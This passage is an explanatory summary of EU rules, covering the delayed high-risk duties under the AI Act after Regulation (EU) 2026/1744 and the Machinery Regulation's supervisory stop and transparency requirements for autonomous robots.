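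These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amendments also clarify the Act's scope, so a robot manufacturer needs to check whether these duties apply directly to its machine.

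The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is more specific about robots. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and lets them stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require them to intervene, and the machine must not operate while this function is off. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also, where relevant, tell operators in an understandable way what they will do and why. The regulation is set to apply from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 covers new machines until then.
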